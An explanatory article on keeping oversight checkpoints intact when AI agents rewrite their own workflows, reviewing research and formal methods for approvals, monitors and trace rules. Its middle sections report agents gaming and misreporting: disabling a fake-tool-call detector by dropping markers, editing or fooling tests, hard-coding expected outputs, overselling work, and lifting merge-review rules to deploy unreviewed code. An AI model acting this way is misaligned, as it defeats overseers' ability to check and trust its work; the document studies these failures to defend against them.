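# Keeping oversight checkpoints intact when an AI agent can redesign its own workflow

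## What does an agent change when it redesigns its workflow, and what is a checkpoint?

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, called the scaffold, that lets it take actions in several steps. The model, today usually a large language model, produces text. The scaffold turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, running a program or paying an invoice, and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next step. The scaffold consists of prompts (the standing instructions to the model), tools, memory and control code.

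A workflow is the arrangement of steps by which an agent does a task. It can be a graph, a computer program or a page of written instructions. A checkpoint is a step at which something other than the agent's own judgement tests, reviews, approves or records its work. Examples include automated tests, a colleague's review, a manager's approval, a log of the agent's actions and a monitor that can stop them. A model that rereads its own answer may catch mistakes, but this is not a checkpoint because it relies on the same judgement that produced the answer.

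An agent that maintains a company's website software might have a workflow with four steps: edit the code, run the tests, get a person's approval, and deploy the new version to customers. Deployment is the protected action, which must not happen unless the new version has passed its checkpoints, here the tests and the approval. The scaffold also keeps a trace, a record of the agent's actions in order. In older systems, an engineer fixed the workflow and the agent filled in the steps. Agents now increasingly rewrite the workflow too, so they can change the tests, the approval step and the trace.

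### Doing a task and changing how tasks get done

Such a system runs two loops. In the inner loop, the agent does a task with its current workflow. The outer loop uses the results of past tasks to search for a better workflow. Both loops may consist of a model editing code, which makes them easy to confuse.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 methods, formally separates the loops. Running the agent's current configuration on a task produces the finished work, a trace and some feedback. An update rule then turns the trace and feedback into a candidate configuration, which replaces the current one only if it is accepted. Moving the tests earlier in the workflow changes the agent and so affects every later release, while fixing a bug on the website changes the product. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent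 as self-evolving only if its updates have a lasting effect on how it acts.

An agent that skips the approval step once, in the inner loop, puts one release at risk, whereas an outer-loop edit that deletes the step removes it from every later release. After that edit, even an agent that follows its workflow faithfully will deploy without asking anyone.

### How one search runs

Research on the outer loop is only a few years old. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program that asks a language model for improved versions of a piece of code and returns the version with the highest score. They then ran the program on its own source code, which changed the scaffold but not the model. With GPT-4, the rewritten program was better at improving other code, including on tasks not used in the rewriting. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it got worse.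 The experiment bears directly on checkpoints because Zelikman and colleagues first put the limits on computing budget in a prompt that the program could edit. Later rounds removed those instructions, so they moved the limits into the description of the scoring function.

A year later, in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had a "meta agent" write entire new agents as Python functions, test each one and store it in an archive that informed the next attempt. They named three choices that define any such search: which agents it can express, how it explores them, and what it scores them on. They noted that the score could include cost, latency or safety as well as performance, but their own experiments used performance.

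*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), which appeared two months after ADAS, treats a workflow as a set of nodes joined by edges. Each node is one call to a language model with its own prompt. The edges are ordinary code, so they can express sequences, branches and loops. Given a set of tasks and a scoring function, the search looks for the workflow that scores highest on those tasks. It can change prompts and code, and insert ready-made operators such as "review and revise", "test" or "ensemble", which takes a vote among several answers. It does not change the model that runs the workflow.

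The search begins with a nearly blank workflow and a validation set, a sample of tasks for comparing candidates. It then repeats one cycle for up to 20 rounds:

1. The search picks a parent from the three best workflows so far and the blank one. Better scores raise the odds, but every workflow in the pool keeps some chance, so that the search does not get stuck on an early favourite. With n workflows in the pool and sᵢ the score of workflow i, the probability of picking it is λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max)), where s_max is the best score, λ sets how much of the choice is uniform and α how strongly scores count.
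2. A second language model receives the parent, the record of earlier edits to it and logs of its errors, and proposes a single modification. Its instructions allow it to "add, modify, or delete nodes, parameters, or prompts".
3. The new workflow runs five times on the validation set, and the search computes its average score.
4. The search records the edit as a success or a failure relative to the parent, and the new workflow becomes available as a parent if it ranks high enough. If the top three stop changing for several rounds, the search ends early.

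Each workflow can have several descendants, so the record forms a tree. The method is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which is best known from programs that play board games.

On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, the starting workflow scored 48.7%. Adding a step that writes and runs Python code raised the score to 52.4%, a vote among several answers raised it to 52.8%, and a more detailed worked solution raised it to 55.1% in round 5. Other edits lowered the score, and three scored zero, presumably because the new code did not run. Some edits were classed as successes or failures on small differences in score. The search tried nearly the same edit, adding a vote, three times on the same parent workflow. These attempts scored 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%, and the record lists the first as a success and the other two as failures.

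Across six benchmarks, the workflows AFlow found averaged 80.3% with GPT-4o-mini, a small model of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best hand-designed method. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025), by an outside team, reports that a 20-round AFlow run cost about 44 US dollars and produced a Python script. Later systems keep the basic design. *HierFlow* (2026) uses a light version of the tree search for parts of a workflow, and *FlowScout* (2026) searches over graphs that contain tool calls as well as model calls.

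Optimizing a workflow for a score can leave out checks that the score doesn't require, as one of AFlow's results shows. Its best workflow for MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, drafts three programs, selects one and tests it. If the tests still fail after a few attempts, a model repairs the program, and the workflow returns the repaired version without testing it again. This is harmless on a benchmark, which runs its own tests afterwards, but in the release workflow the same structure would pass untested code to the next step.

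### What is open to editing

AFlow edits prompts and the order of steps. Zhou and colleagues find that newer systems can edit almost everything else. They sort the editable parts into assets (memory, tools, context and skills, which are reusable written procedures), architecture (the control code, the workflow and the division of labour among several agents) and the model's parameters. Of the 108 methods they collected, 75 first appeared in 2026 and 25 in 2025. The collection is curated, so these counts are a better guide to research activity than to how well the methods work. Commercial products mostly confine lasting changes to memory and skills, but a few go further. DeepSeek Harness, for example, packages sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach), storage and the execution loop as plugins, and agents can test replacements in the running system.

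The edits can be large. *VERSE* (2026) describes one round in which the winning candidate was a 40-kilobyte package of eight files, containing control code, a system prompt, a workflow, three skills, notes on tools and a memory file. A reviewer would have to read a lot of material to confirm that such a package leaves every checkpoint in place.

An edit can also weaken a checkpoint without removing it from the workflow diagram. The search in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) can change, among other things, how strict the agent's internal checks are, when checking stops and what happens when evidence is insufficient. Those are self-checks, but an edit can weaken a review by someone else in the same way. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who may either suggest changes or insist that failing tests be dealt with before a patch goes in.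 The diagram is the same in both cases, but the reviewer can stop a bad patch only in the second.

Designers can also put some parts of a workflow off limits. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, let an agent rewrite its whole procedure for proving theorems, while a small fixed program outside the agent's control rechecks every proof and keeps the score. The share of held-out problems solved still rose from 12.7% to 45.1% over 15 generations. So an agent can make large gains without control over its own checks, at least where checking is automatic and success is exactly defined. When a person approves a software release, the checking isn't automatic and success isn't exactly defined.

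### Why the search pushes against a checkpoint

Suppose the company scores its release agent on results and speed. A good release earns 1 point, and every minute it takes subtracts 0.01 points. Waiting for a person's approval takes 30 minutes, so an edit that deletes the approval step raises the score by 0.30 points on every release, and the gain shows up in the first trial.

The benefit of the approval is much harder to see. Suppose it prevents one harmful release in every 200 tasks. If the search tries the shortened workflow on 50 sample tasks, there is about a 78% chance (0.995⁵⁰) that the sample includes no case the approval would have caught, so the data show a faster workflow with no drawback. The trial would need about 600 tasks to have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful release.

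The search can also propose a deletion again after it has been rejected. If it tests the same deletion twice, on fresh tasks each time, the chance that at least one test shows no problem is about 95%.

A larger sample does not solve the problem if the score penalizes harm too lightly. Suppose a harmful release earns 0 points instead of 1. The approval then prevents an average loss of 0.005 points per release but lowers the score by 0.30, so even a search with unlimited data would delete it to raise the score. The approval breaks even only if a harmful release lowers the score by 60 points. Many companies would consider a serious outage or a data leak much worse than the loss of 60 ordinary releases, but somebody has to include that penalty in the score. Even then, the penalty has no effect in the 78% of trials in which nothing goes wrong.

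Real searches are in some respects worse placed than this one. Trials normally run in a test environment with no customers, so a bad release harms nobody, however many tasks are run. A human reviewer is also unlikely to take part, because 20 rounds of 50 tasks, at 30 minutes each, would take 500 hours. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of workflow optimization, makes the general point that a resource-intensive verifier can use up most of a search's budget. The sample of tasks may also be skewed. AFlow builds its validation set from problems on which the blank workflow's score varied over five runs. A task that goes wrong once in 200 runs will show no variation in five runs about 97.5% of the time, so the filter would tend to leave it out.

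AFlow's search does not penalize slow workflows. Zhang and colleagues log the cost of each workflow, but the search maximizes only the score. The delay from an approval step would therefore not lower the score, and the step would not raise it on tasks where it changes no answer. Whether the step survived would depend on chance and on how often the optimizing model proposed deleting it.

Other systems do take cost into account. *Work Agents* (2026) describes a model trained to design scaffolds using reward, latency and cost together, and it treats repeated inspections and human corrections as evidence of where a workflow could cut delays and rework. The commercial incentive is also strong. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) reports that, in one organization's production system, turning agents' repeated behavior into fixed workflows cut costs by more than 70% while volume doubled. The organization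 kept human review of the final logic because a pattern could otherwise become permanent after being seen too few times.

The arithmetic doesn't depend on what the agent wants, because the score determines which deletions the search keeps. A search that proposed deletions at random, with no model involved, would keep the same ones. An agent that wanted to escape oversight would be an additional problem. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses AFlow to test whether ordinary workflow optimization reduces safety without any such motive or outside attacker.

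Some checks are redundant and some do damage, so an organization that froze every step of every workflow would keep a lot of waste. In AFlow's run on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, round 5 added a review step that altered answers without any further reasoning, and accuracy fell. *SkillMOO* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) searched for sets of skills that raise a coding agent's pass rate and lower its cost. Removing skills was the most frequent of the 38 edits analysed, and the pass rate rose in 13 of the 16 cases. The edits came from a filtered record of the search, so the figures are suggestive only.

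The two are hard to tell apart. In two of the edits that Gong and colleagues analysed, the search cut guidance that had never been triggered. Cost fell both times and the pass rate did not improve. That guidance may have been useless, or it may have covered a situation that the test tasks did not contain. Zhou and colleagues define a workflow stage's contribution as the average difference in score between running the workflow with the stage and bypassing it. They warn that a small average can hide a benefit on rare failures. A duplicate code-style check and an approval that stops one disaster in 200 releases can both score close to zero on that measure.

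## Do agents remove or bypass the checks on their own work?

Some agents do remove or bypass these checks. In the best-documented case, an agent rewriting its own code removed markers researchers had added to catch false reports. Much more evidence comes from ordinary coding tasks, during which agents have deleted failing tests, skipped required reviews and switched off monitors. These acts are good evidence of what agents do when a check gets in the way. Because most of them affected a single task, they are weaker evidence of how often a search for better workflows would make such a change permanent.

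### An agent that disabled a detector

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite itself over 80 rounds. The first version was the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, preferring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studied the logs of its benchmark runs, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The system then tested the new version on a coding benchmark and added it to the archive if it ran and could still edit code. The agents could not change the archive or the rule for picking parents.

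The share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports from open-source projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. Some edits added checking. For example, later versions make several attempts at a problem and use another model call to choose among them. The researchers ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits and found no harmful behavior in these runs.

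The removal happened in a separate run of 150 rounds, meant to fix a fault in the agent's reports. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one log it listed six passing tests that it had never run. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, adds in its post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that these fake logs became part of the agent's context, so it later treated its changes as already tested.

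The researchers scored each new version from 0 to 2 on avoiding fake tool calls. To detect these calls, they had the scaffold write special markers into the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. A model that imitates tool use tends to copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text indicates a fake call. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers. They also hid the detection code, because they had found that agents gamed the score more often when the code was visible.

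One version scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had tried, among other things, deleting invented tool results from the output. Another version reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage, because it had stopped writing the markers that the detector looked for. A comment in the new code describes the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which reads like routine tidying. The detector still ran, but without the markers it couldn't catch invented results, and the model could go on producing them. The detector had become an emptied checkpoint, meaning one that still runs but no longer tests what it was meant to test.

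The agent could not change the detector, but it could edit the code that wrote the markers the detector needed to work. According to Sakana AI, the researchers noticed because the archive records every change. This version had the best scores of the run, so anyone who looked only at scores would have picked it.

The case shows that a self-modifying agent can disable a check despite an explicit instruction, but not how often this happens. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe in detail one version of the agent that did so. They tested each version on only three tasks and used a model from 2024. Sakana AI mentions "some cases" but gives no count.

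A later experiment points the other way. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a system called AIDE² rewrite a research agent for eight days. Each candidate agent could see one score while it worked on a task, but AIDE² used a different score, computed on data the candidate never saw, to decide which rewrites to keep. It accepted seven of 99 proposals. The researchers then tested for reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The test used a type of task that had played no part in the search, speeding up kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips). Roughly, an agent was reward hacking if its kernel looked faster in an isolated test but the gain did not carry over to training a real model. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last. An agent that the company's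 engineers had developed over two years had a rate of 39%.

These rates come from 38 combinations of kernel and training program, so the number of cases fell from about 21 to about 12, and part of that drop could be noise. Srikanth and colleagues also can't tell which rewrites caused it. The hidden score plausibly explains the drop, because a rewrite that only inflated the visible score would have gained nothing on the hidden one.

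In the same run, the final agent repaired a check. One task's hidden scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the agent added a patch that prevented this. The repair was sensible and probably also protected the agent's score, but it shows that the agent's code could affect how its hidden evaluation ran. The agent could have made a harmful change in the same place, and someone would have had to read the patch to tell the difference.

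### Losing safety without losing a step

A redesign can also make an agent less safe without deleting anything. Shao and colleagues ran AFlow's workflow search for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with the model Qwen2.5-72B. The search started from a workflow with a single step that generates an answer. They then gave the first workflow and the best workflow a set of requests for harmful code. From the first to the best, the share of requests refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

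The optimized workflow writes three answers independently and then picks one, which looks harmless. This helps on programming exercises because three attempts are more likely than one to include a correct answer. On harmful requests, the picking step tended to choose the most complete answer. In one example, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages simulating an attack.

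To estimate how large this effect could be, suppose each draft refuses with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the picking step never chooses a refusal when it has an alternative. The workflow then refuses only if all three drafts do, which happens 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The close match may be partly luck, because real drafts of an answer to the same request resemble each other, which should make three refusals more common than this. Still, a step that compares answers for quality will rarely choose a refusal.

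The attempted fix was an instruction to pay attention to safety, given to the step that picks among the drafts. It raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1% and lowered the share of harmful answers from 83.1% to 77.5%. If each draft still refused as often as the original workflow, which was 36.3% of the time, a picking step that always chose an available refusal would have refused at least that often. So either the instruction seldom changed the choice, or the search had also made the drafts less cautious.

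Shao and colleagues found a similar loss when they changed an agent's memory but not its model. A coding agent built on a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds collecting strategies from ordinary software tasks. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4%. Reminding the agent to treat the memories only as references raised the rate to 66.9%.

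Neither experiment involved removing a checkpoint in the sense used here, because a refusal depends on the model's own judgement. The AFlow result also comes from one model and one optimized workflow, and only about a third of harmful requests were refused to begin with. Still, it is direct evidence that a search can discard a safety property that its score does not measure, and a reviewer who compared the two workflow diagrams would have seen only an added step.

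### Tests that an agent can pass only by cheating

Coding experiments can measure how often agents bypass a check on their work. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding problems to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected result of a single test, for example from 2 to 3. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking its instructions, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheated.

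On 349 conflicting tasks based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on the one-off version. Rates were much lower on self-contained programming puzzles, and GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off ones.

Claude models mostly bypassed the tests by editing them. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that detected a particular test, code that changed its output based on how many times the test had called it, and objects that compared as equal to anything. Those three methods leave the test file unchanged, so a rule against editing tests would not cover them.

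Zhong and colleagues also measured what changes the rate:

- With looser instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting puzzles. Strict instructions to stop and report a faulty test cut this to 1%. The same instructions left o3 at 33%, and they made less difference on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 went from 66% to 54%.
- An option to end the task and ask for a person's help cut GPT-5's rate on the larger tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.
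- Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered honest performance. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and worked well on Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them. It did not stop the other methods.
- Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

The models date from 2025 and several generations have replaced them, so the rates are not reliable estimates for current agents. The tasks are also artificial, because a working programmer rarely meets a test that no correct program can pass and usually has a colleague to ask.

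### When agents pass the tests and the work is no better

An agent can also defeat a check by learning to satisfy it without doing the work. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 steps to improve a piece of code against a visible score, then measured the result in a more realistic setting. They counted a case as reward hacking when the visible score improved but the realistic one did not. This happened in 73.8% of attempts to speed up kernels and 46.8% of attempts at optimization puzzles such as scheduling and packing. The share of kernel tasks with visible success exceeded the share with real success by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

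Despite the title, these agents improved a product and did not rewrite their own workflow. The definition is broad, since it includes honest optimizations that don't carry over to the realistic setting. The study is best read as measuring how quickly a visible test loses its value when an agent works against it for a long time.

Asking the agent to review its own history for signs of hacking gave mixed results. On kernels, a review after each apparent improvement lowered the hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1%. On the puzzles, the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8% with the same review.

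In a follow-up, *SpecBench*, the same team (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined the causes of such gaps. They set 30 larger programming tasks with visible tests that cover features one at a time and hidden tests that combine them. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but many of the programs failed hidden ones. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often the cause was bad engineering, where the agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together.

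In one of the rare exploits, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. It stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

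### What agents do in ordinary use

Transluce, a research organization that studies AI behavior, has measured how often agents weaken checks in real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 coding sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own use of coding agents. Transluce looked for "monitor evasion", in which the agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, and "overselling", in which it describes its work to the user too favorably.

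| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions judged for monitor evasion | 4,990 | 3,671 |
| Any monitor evasion | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged the cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* prints its full instructions for monitor evasion. The model had to decide whether there was a check on the agent's work, whether the check applied to the work in question, whether the agent weakened it, and whether the user had knowingly allowed that. A case is severe if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching customers, or if the conduct was flagrant, as when an agent reasons that a check will block it and then disables the check.

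In one severe case, a project's settings required a reviewer to approve new code before anyone could merge it. An agent removed the requirement, merged its own changes and put the requirement back. The merge triggered an automatic deployment. In another severe case, a script stopped an agent from writing code that it was supposed to delegate, and the agent deleted the script's trigger. In a typical milder case, an agent adds an option to skip the automatic checks when it saves its work, without any sign that a check had failed.

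The 14.7% includes cases where the agent openly told the user about the bypass, the check was faulty, or the agent restored the check afterwards. Many users would accept such conduct, so the severe cases are a better measure of the problem. Even some of those may have had the user's tacit consent. In one of them, the agent repeatedly overrode the merge rules while its user simply asked for more changes.

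The difference between the two datasets is too large to be chance, since 1.9% is about 95 sessions and 0.0% of 3,671 is at most one. One SWE-chat user accounts for 41 of the severe cases, possibly because that user had written detailed review rules, which gave the agents more rules to break. Without those 41 cases, the rate would be roughly 1%. Many coding sessions contain no check, so a dataset with fewer review rules will show less evasion even if the agents behave identically.

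That can't be the whole explanation, because overselling was also about six times as common in SWE-chat, and an agent can oversell its work whether or not there is a review. The two groups probably differed in their tasks, models and supervision, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. Nearly four-fifths of the SWE-chat sessions judged for monitor evasion used one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Neither figure is a reliable forecast for an organization's own agents.

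AI companies have seen such behavior in their own work too. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing routine engineering had disabled safety monitoring and that it had no satisfying explanation yet, according to *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026).

### Why it happens

Some of the cases found in real use could be errors by the judging model. Severe cases are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms could make up much of the count. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of the SWE-chat sessions, about 50 cases would be false, or half the total. To guard against this, Transluce staff checked flagged sessions by hand, and while they were refining the judge's instructions, they had a second model argue against each severe verdict. But the study gives no error rate for the finished judge.

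Judges also miss cases. Zhong and colleagues tested older judging models on transcripts known to contain cheating. The judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on puzzles but only 42–65% on the larger tasks. In one transcript, an agent justified wrong behavior as "backward compatibility" and the judge accepted it. So the true rate in real use could be higher or lower than 1.9%. The marker case and the cheating rates in ImpossibleBench do not depend on a judging model, because anyone can read the marker edit and every pass in ImpossibleBench is a violation.

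Faulty tests are a more serious complication for ImpossibleBench. In one example, the altered test required two values to differ when they should have been the same, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 restored the correct version. That broke the rule against editing tests but improved the test. The high rates thus overstate how readily an agent would weaken a sound check. This defence doesn't cover creating an object that compares as equal to everything, because that damages the product to satisfy a bad test.

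Under Transluce's instructions, fixing a wrong test is legitimate as long as the test can still catch the errors it was meant to catch. Agents in those sessions often said that a failing test concerned unrelated files or an older problem. They seldom checked, though some of them were probably right.

Unclear instructions matter. Changing the wording alone produced the drop from 92% to 1% on the puzzles, and the option to ask for help worked well on two of the three models for which Zhong and colleagues give results. Many agents seem to cheat because they have to finish a task and see no permitted way to do so. That is encouraging, because clear instructions and a way to stop are easy to provide. But the better wording had much less effect on larger tasks, and in real use some agents recalled the rule correctly and broke it anyway. One noted that the user had explicitly asked for a full review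 process, decided that the fix was too small to need it, and went ahead without it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* attributes many of the severe cases to this kind of overeagerness.

Optimization pressure best explains the cases closest to workflow redesign. The search kept the table of stored answers because it scored higher than a real compiler that was also available. The version without markers also scored highest, despite an explicit instruction to leave the markers alone. Clearer wording might have made that edit less likely in any one round, but over 150 rounds it had to appear only once, and the search then kept it because it scored higher.

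## What exactly has to stay the same when the rest may change?

An organization that lets an agent redesign its workflow has to say in advance which changes are off limits. "Keep the approval step" is too loose a rule, because an agent can keep a check and still defeat it, as the agent did when it left its detector running but stopped writing markers.

### Seven conditions for an intact checkpoint

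A checkpoint is intact if it meets seven conditions. In the release workflow, each condition rules out a failure that the earlier ones allow:

1. **The checkpoint exists.** An edit that deletes the approval step breaks this condition.
2. **It covers every path.** The agent adds a fast route for urgent fixes that goes straight from testing to deployment. The approval step still exists, but only on the ordinary route.
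3. **It comes before the action.** The urgent route now passes through the approval step, but the step only sends a request and moves on. The new version goes live half an hour before the manager answers.
4. **It concerns the exact version acted on.** The workflow waits for the answer. In the meantime the agent fixes one more bug, and it then deploys a version that the manager never approved.
5. **The checker is independent.** The agent leaves the version alone but gets the approval from a second agent whose instructions it wrote. An agent that can edit the tests has the same kind of control over an automated check.
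6. **The checker sees the true work.** An independent manager approves the right version after reading a summary that leaves out a change to the payment code.
7. **A refusal binds.** The manager reads the whole change and refuses. The workflow logs the refusal and deploys anyway, or it sends the same version to other managers until one agrees. If each manager would wrongly approve a bad version one time in ten, independently of the others, asking five of them raises the chance of a wrong approval to 41%.

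A program can test existence and coverage on the workflow graph. Order, version and refusal are visible in the trace of a run. Independence and a true view of the work are harder to establish because they depend on who controls the checker and what information reaches it.

### Coverage and order, stated exactly

For coverage, we can model the workflow as a graph with a start node s, a set P of nodes that perform the protected action, and a set C of nodes that carry out its checkpoint. Coverage holds if deleting every node in C leaves no path from s to any node in P. Any path that avoided the checkpoint would remain after the deletion, so if none remains, every path from s to P goes through the checkpoint.

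*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks agent workflows before they run. The tool can check a weak condition, that the graph contains a human step somewhere, and can also check coverage for a chosen set of sensitive tools. The workflow with the urgent route meets the weak condition but fails coverage, because the path from editing to testing to deployment remains when the approval step is removed.

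C should contain only the steps that approve releases. Agentproof's coverage check deletes all human steps, so it would count a step in which a person picks a banner color as cover for a deployment. If a release needs both tests and an approval, each needs its own deletion test. Suppose one route has only the tests and another has only the approval. Deleting both checkpoints at once would cut off deployment, so the workflow would appear to pass even though neither route has both checks.

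The graph doesn't show whether the approval step waited for an answer or which version the answer was about, so those conditions require a rule on traces. Let h be the digest of a version, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, which in practice changes whenever any file changes. The rule allows a deployment of version h only if there is an earlier approval of h that is still valid. In symbols, if event eᵢ in the trace is deploy(h), then for some j < i the event eⱼ is approve(h), and that approval is still valid at step i. An approval is valid if an authorized person other than the agent gave it and it has not expired, been used up or been cancelled by a later refusal.

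Many business rules have this shape. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, give the examples of not shipping a product until payment is confirmed and not processing a transaction above $10,000 without human authorization. They write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U) to ordinary logic. Leaving validity aside, the order rule for one version is:

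(¬deploy(h) U approve(h)) ∨ □¬deploy(h)

The first half means that h is not deployed until someone approves it. The second half covers runs in which h is never deployed. Without it, a run that abandoned h before approval would break the rule, because "until" also requires the approval to happen eventually.

### A rule that allows what it should forbid

Such a rule is easy to get wrong. *Agentproof* includes an example policy for deployment approval, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, where F stands for "eventually". On the usual reading, this requires an approval after every deployment. An agent can therefore satisfy the rule by deploying first and getting approval afterwards, but it breaks the rule if it gets approval, deploys and stops.

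Agentproof's own monitor applies a weaker version. After a deployment it waits for an approval, and it reports a violation only if a second deployment comes first. The two rules give these verdicts on short traces:

| Trace | Printed rule, as the monitor applies it | Needed rule |
|---|---|---|
| approve v1, deploy v1 | allowed | allowed |
| deploy v1, approve v1 | allowed | violation |
| deploy v1 | allowed | violation |
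| approve v1, deploy v2 | allowed | violation |
| approve v1, approve v2, deploy v1, deploy v2 | violation | allowed |

Agentproof's policy language can't express the needed rule directly because it has no operators for the past and doesn't allow "not" inside "until". Xavier and colleagues report that all 15 of their example policies fit the language, but they warn that the same team wrote the policies and designed the language, so requirements that didn't fit were unlikely to come up. The deployment policy looks like an example of this. The tool's coverage check gets the order right for the graph, but not for versions. Without the digest, even "no deployment until an approval" would be too weak, because the first approval would satisfy it permanently and every later release would pass.

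A simple safeguard is to test each rule on a few traces where the right verdict is obvious, as in the table. *Tether* (2026), which describes a policy engine for monitoring agents, adds a more thorough check. Its benchmark policy has 24 rules plus many exceptions, too many to check reliably by eye. The user states a shorter condition that the policy should guarantee, and a language model tries either to prove it or to find a trace that breaks it. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a faulty proof is rejected. But the user can still state the wrong condition. A correct proof of "deploy, then eventually approve" would not show that the policy requires approval before deployment.

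### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

The faulty rule and the needed rule belong to different classes. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and every trace that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) restates an earlier result that every condition on single traces is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

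The order rule is a safety property, because an unapproved deployment breaks it at once and a later approval doesn't undo the violation. "Every deployment eventually gets an approval" is a liveness property, because the approvals could still come no matter how many unapproved deployments there have been.

This difference determines what a simple monitor can enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that monitors that watch a system step by step and can only halt it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor observes a single run, so its decision can't depend on other runs. It can't see future steps, so it must stop a run that has broken the rule even if a later step might have repaired the damage. And it must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets these three requirements is a safety property.

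Halting the agent can't enforce every safety property. The rule "No known security hole stays open for more than 24 hours" is broken at a definite moment, but halting the agent doesn't keep the 24 hours from running out. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) refines the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For a deadline, the organization needs another safeguard, such as an alert to a person who can act.

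A monitor that blocks every deployment satisfies the order rule but is useless. Theorists therefore also require a monitor to leave runs that follow the rule unchanged, a property they call transparency.

More capable monitors can enforce more policies. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied edit automata, which can suppress an agent's actions and insert actions of their own. An edit automaton can hold actions back while the agent continues as if they had happened, then release them once the whole sequence is acceptable. This lets it enforce what they call renewal properties, under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. These include all safety properties and some liveness properties.

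One of their examples is the rule that a run that does anything must eventually perform an audit. An edit automaton can enforce this rule, but a monitor that can only halt the system can't, because at any moment the audit might still come. In the release workflow, an edit automaton would hold a deployment until the agent had written the required log entry, then let both through. If the agent never wrote the entry, the new version would never reach customers.

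The method works only for actions that can wait. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email and then let the program read the reply. A deployment raises the same problem if the agent's next step is to measure how customers respond.

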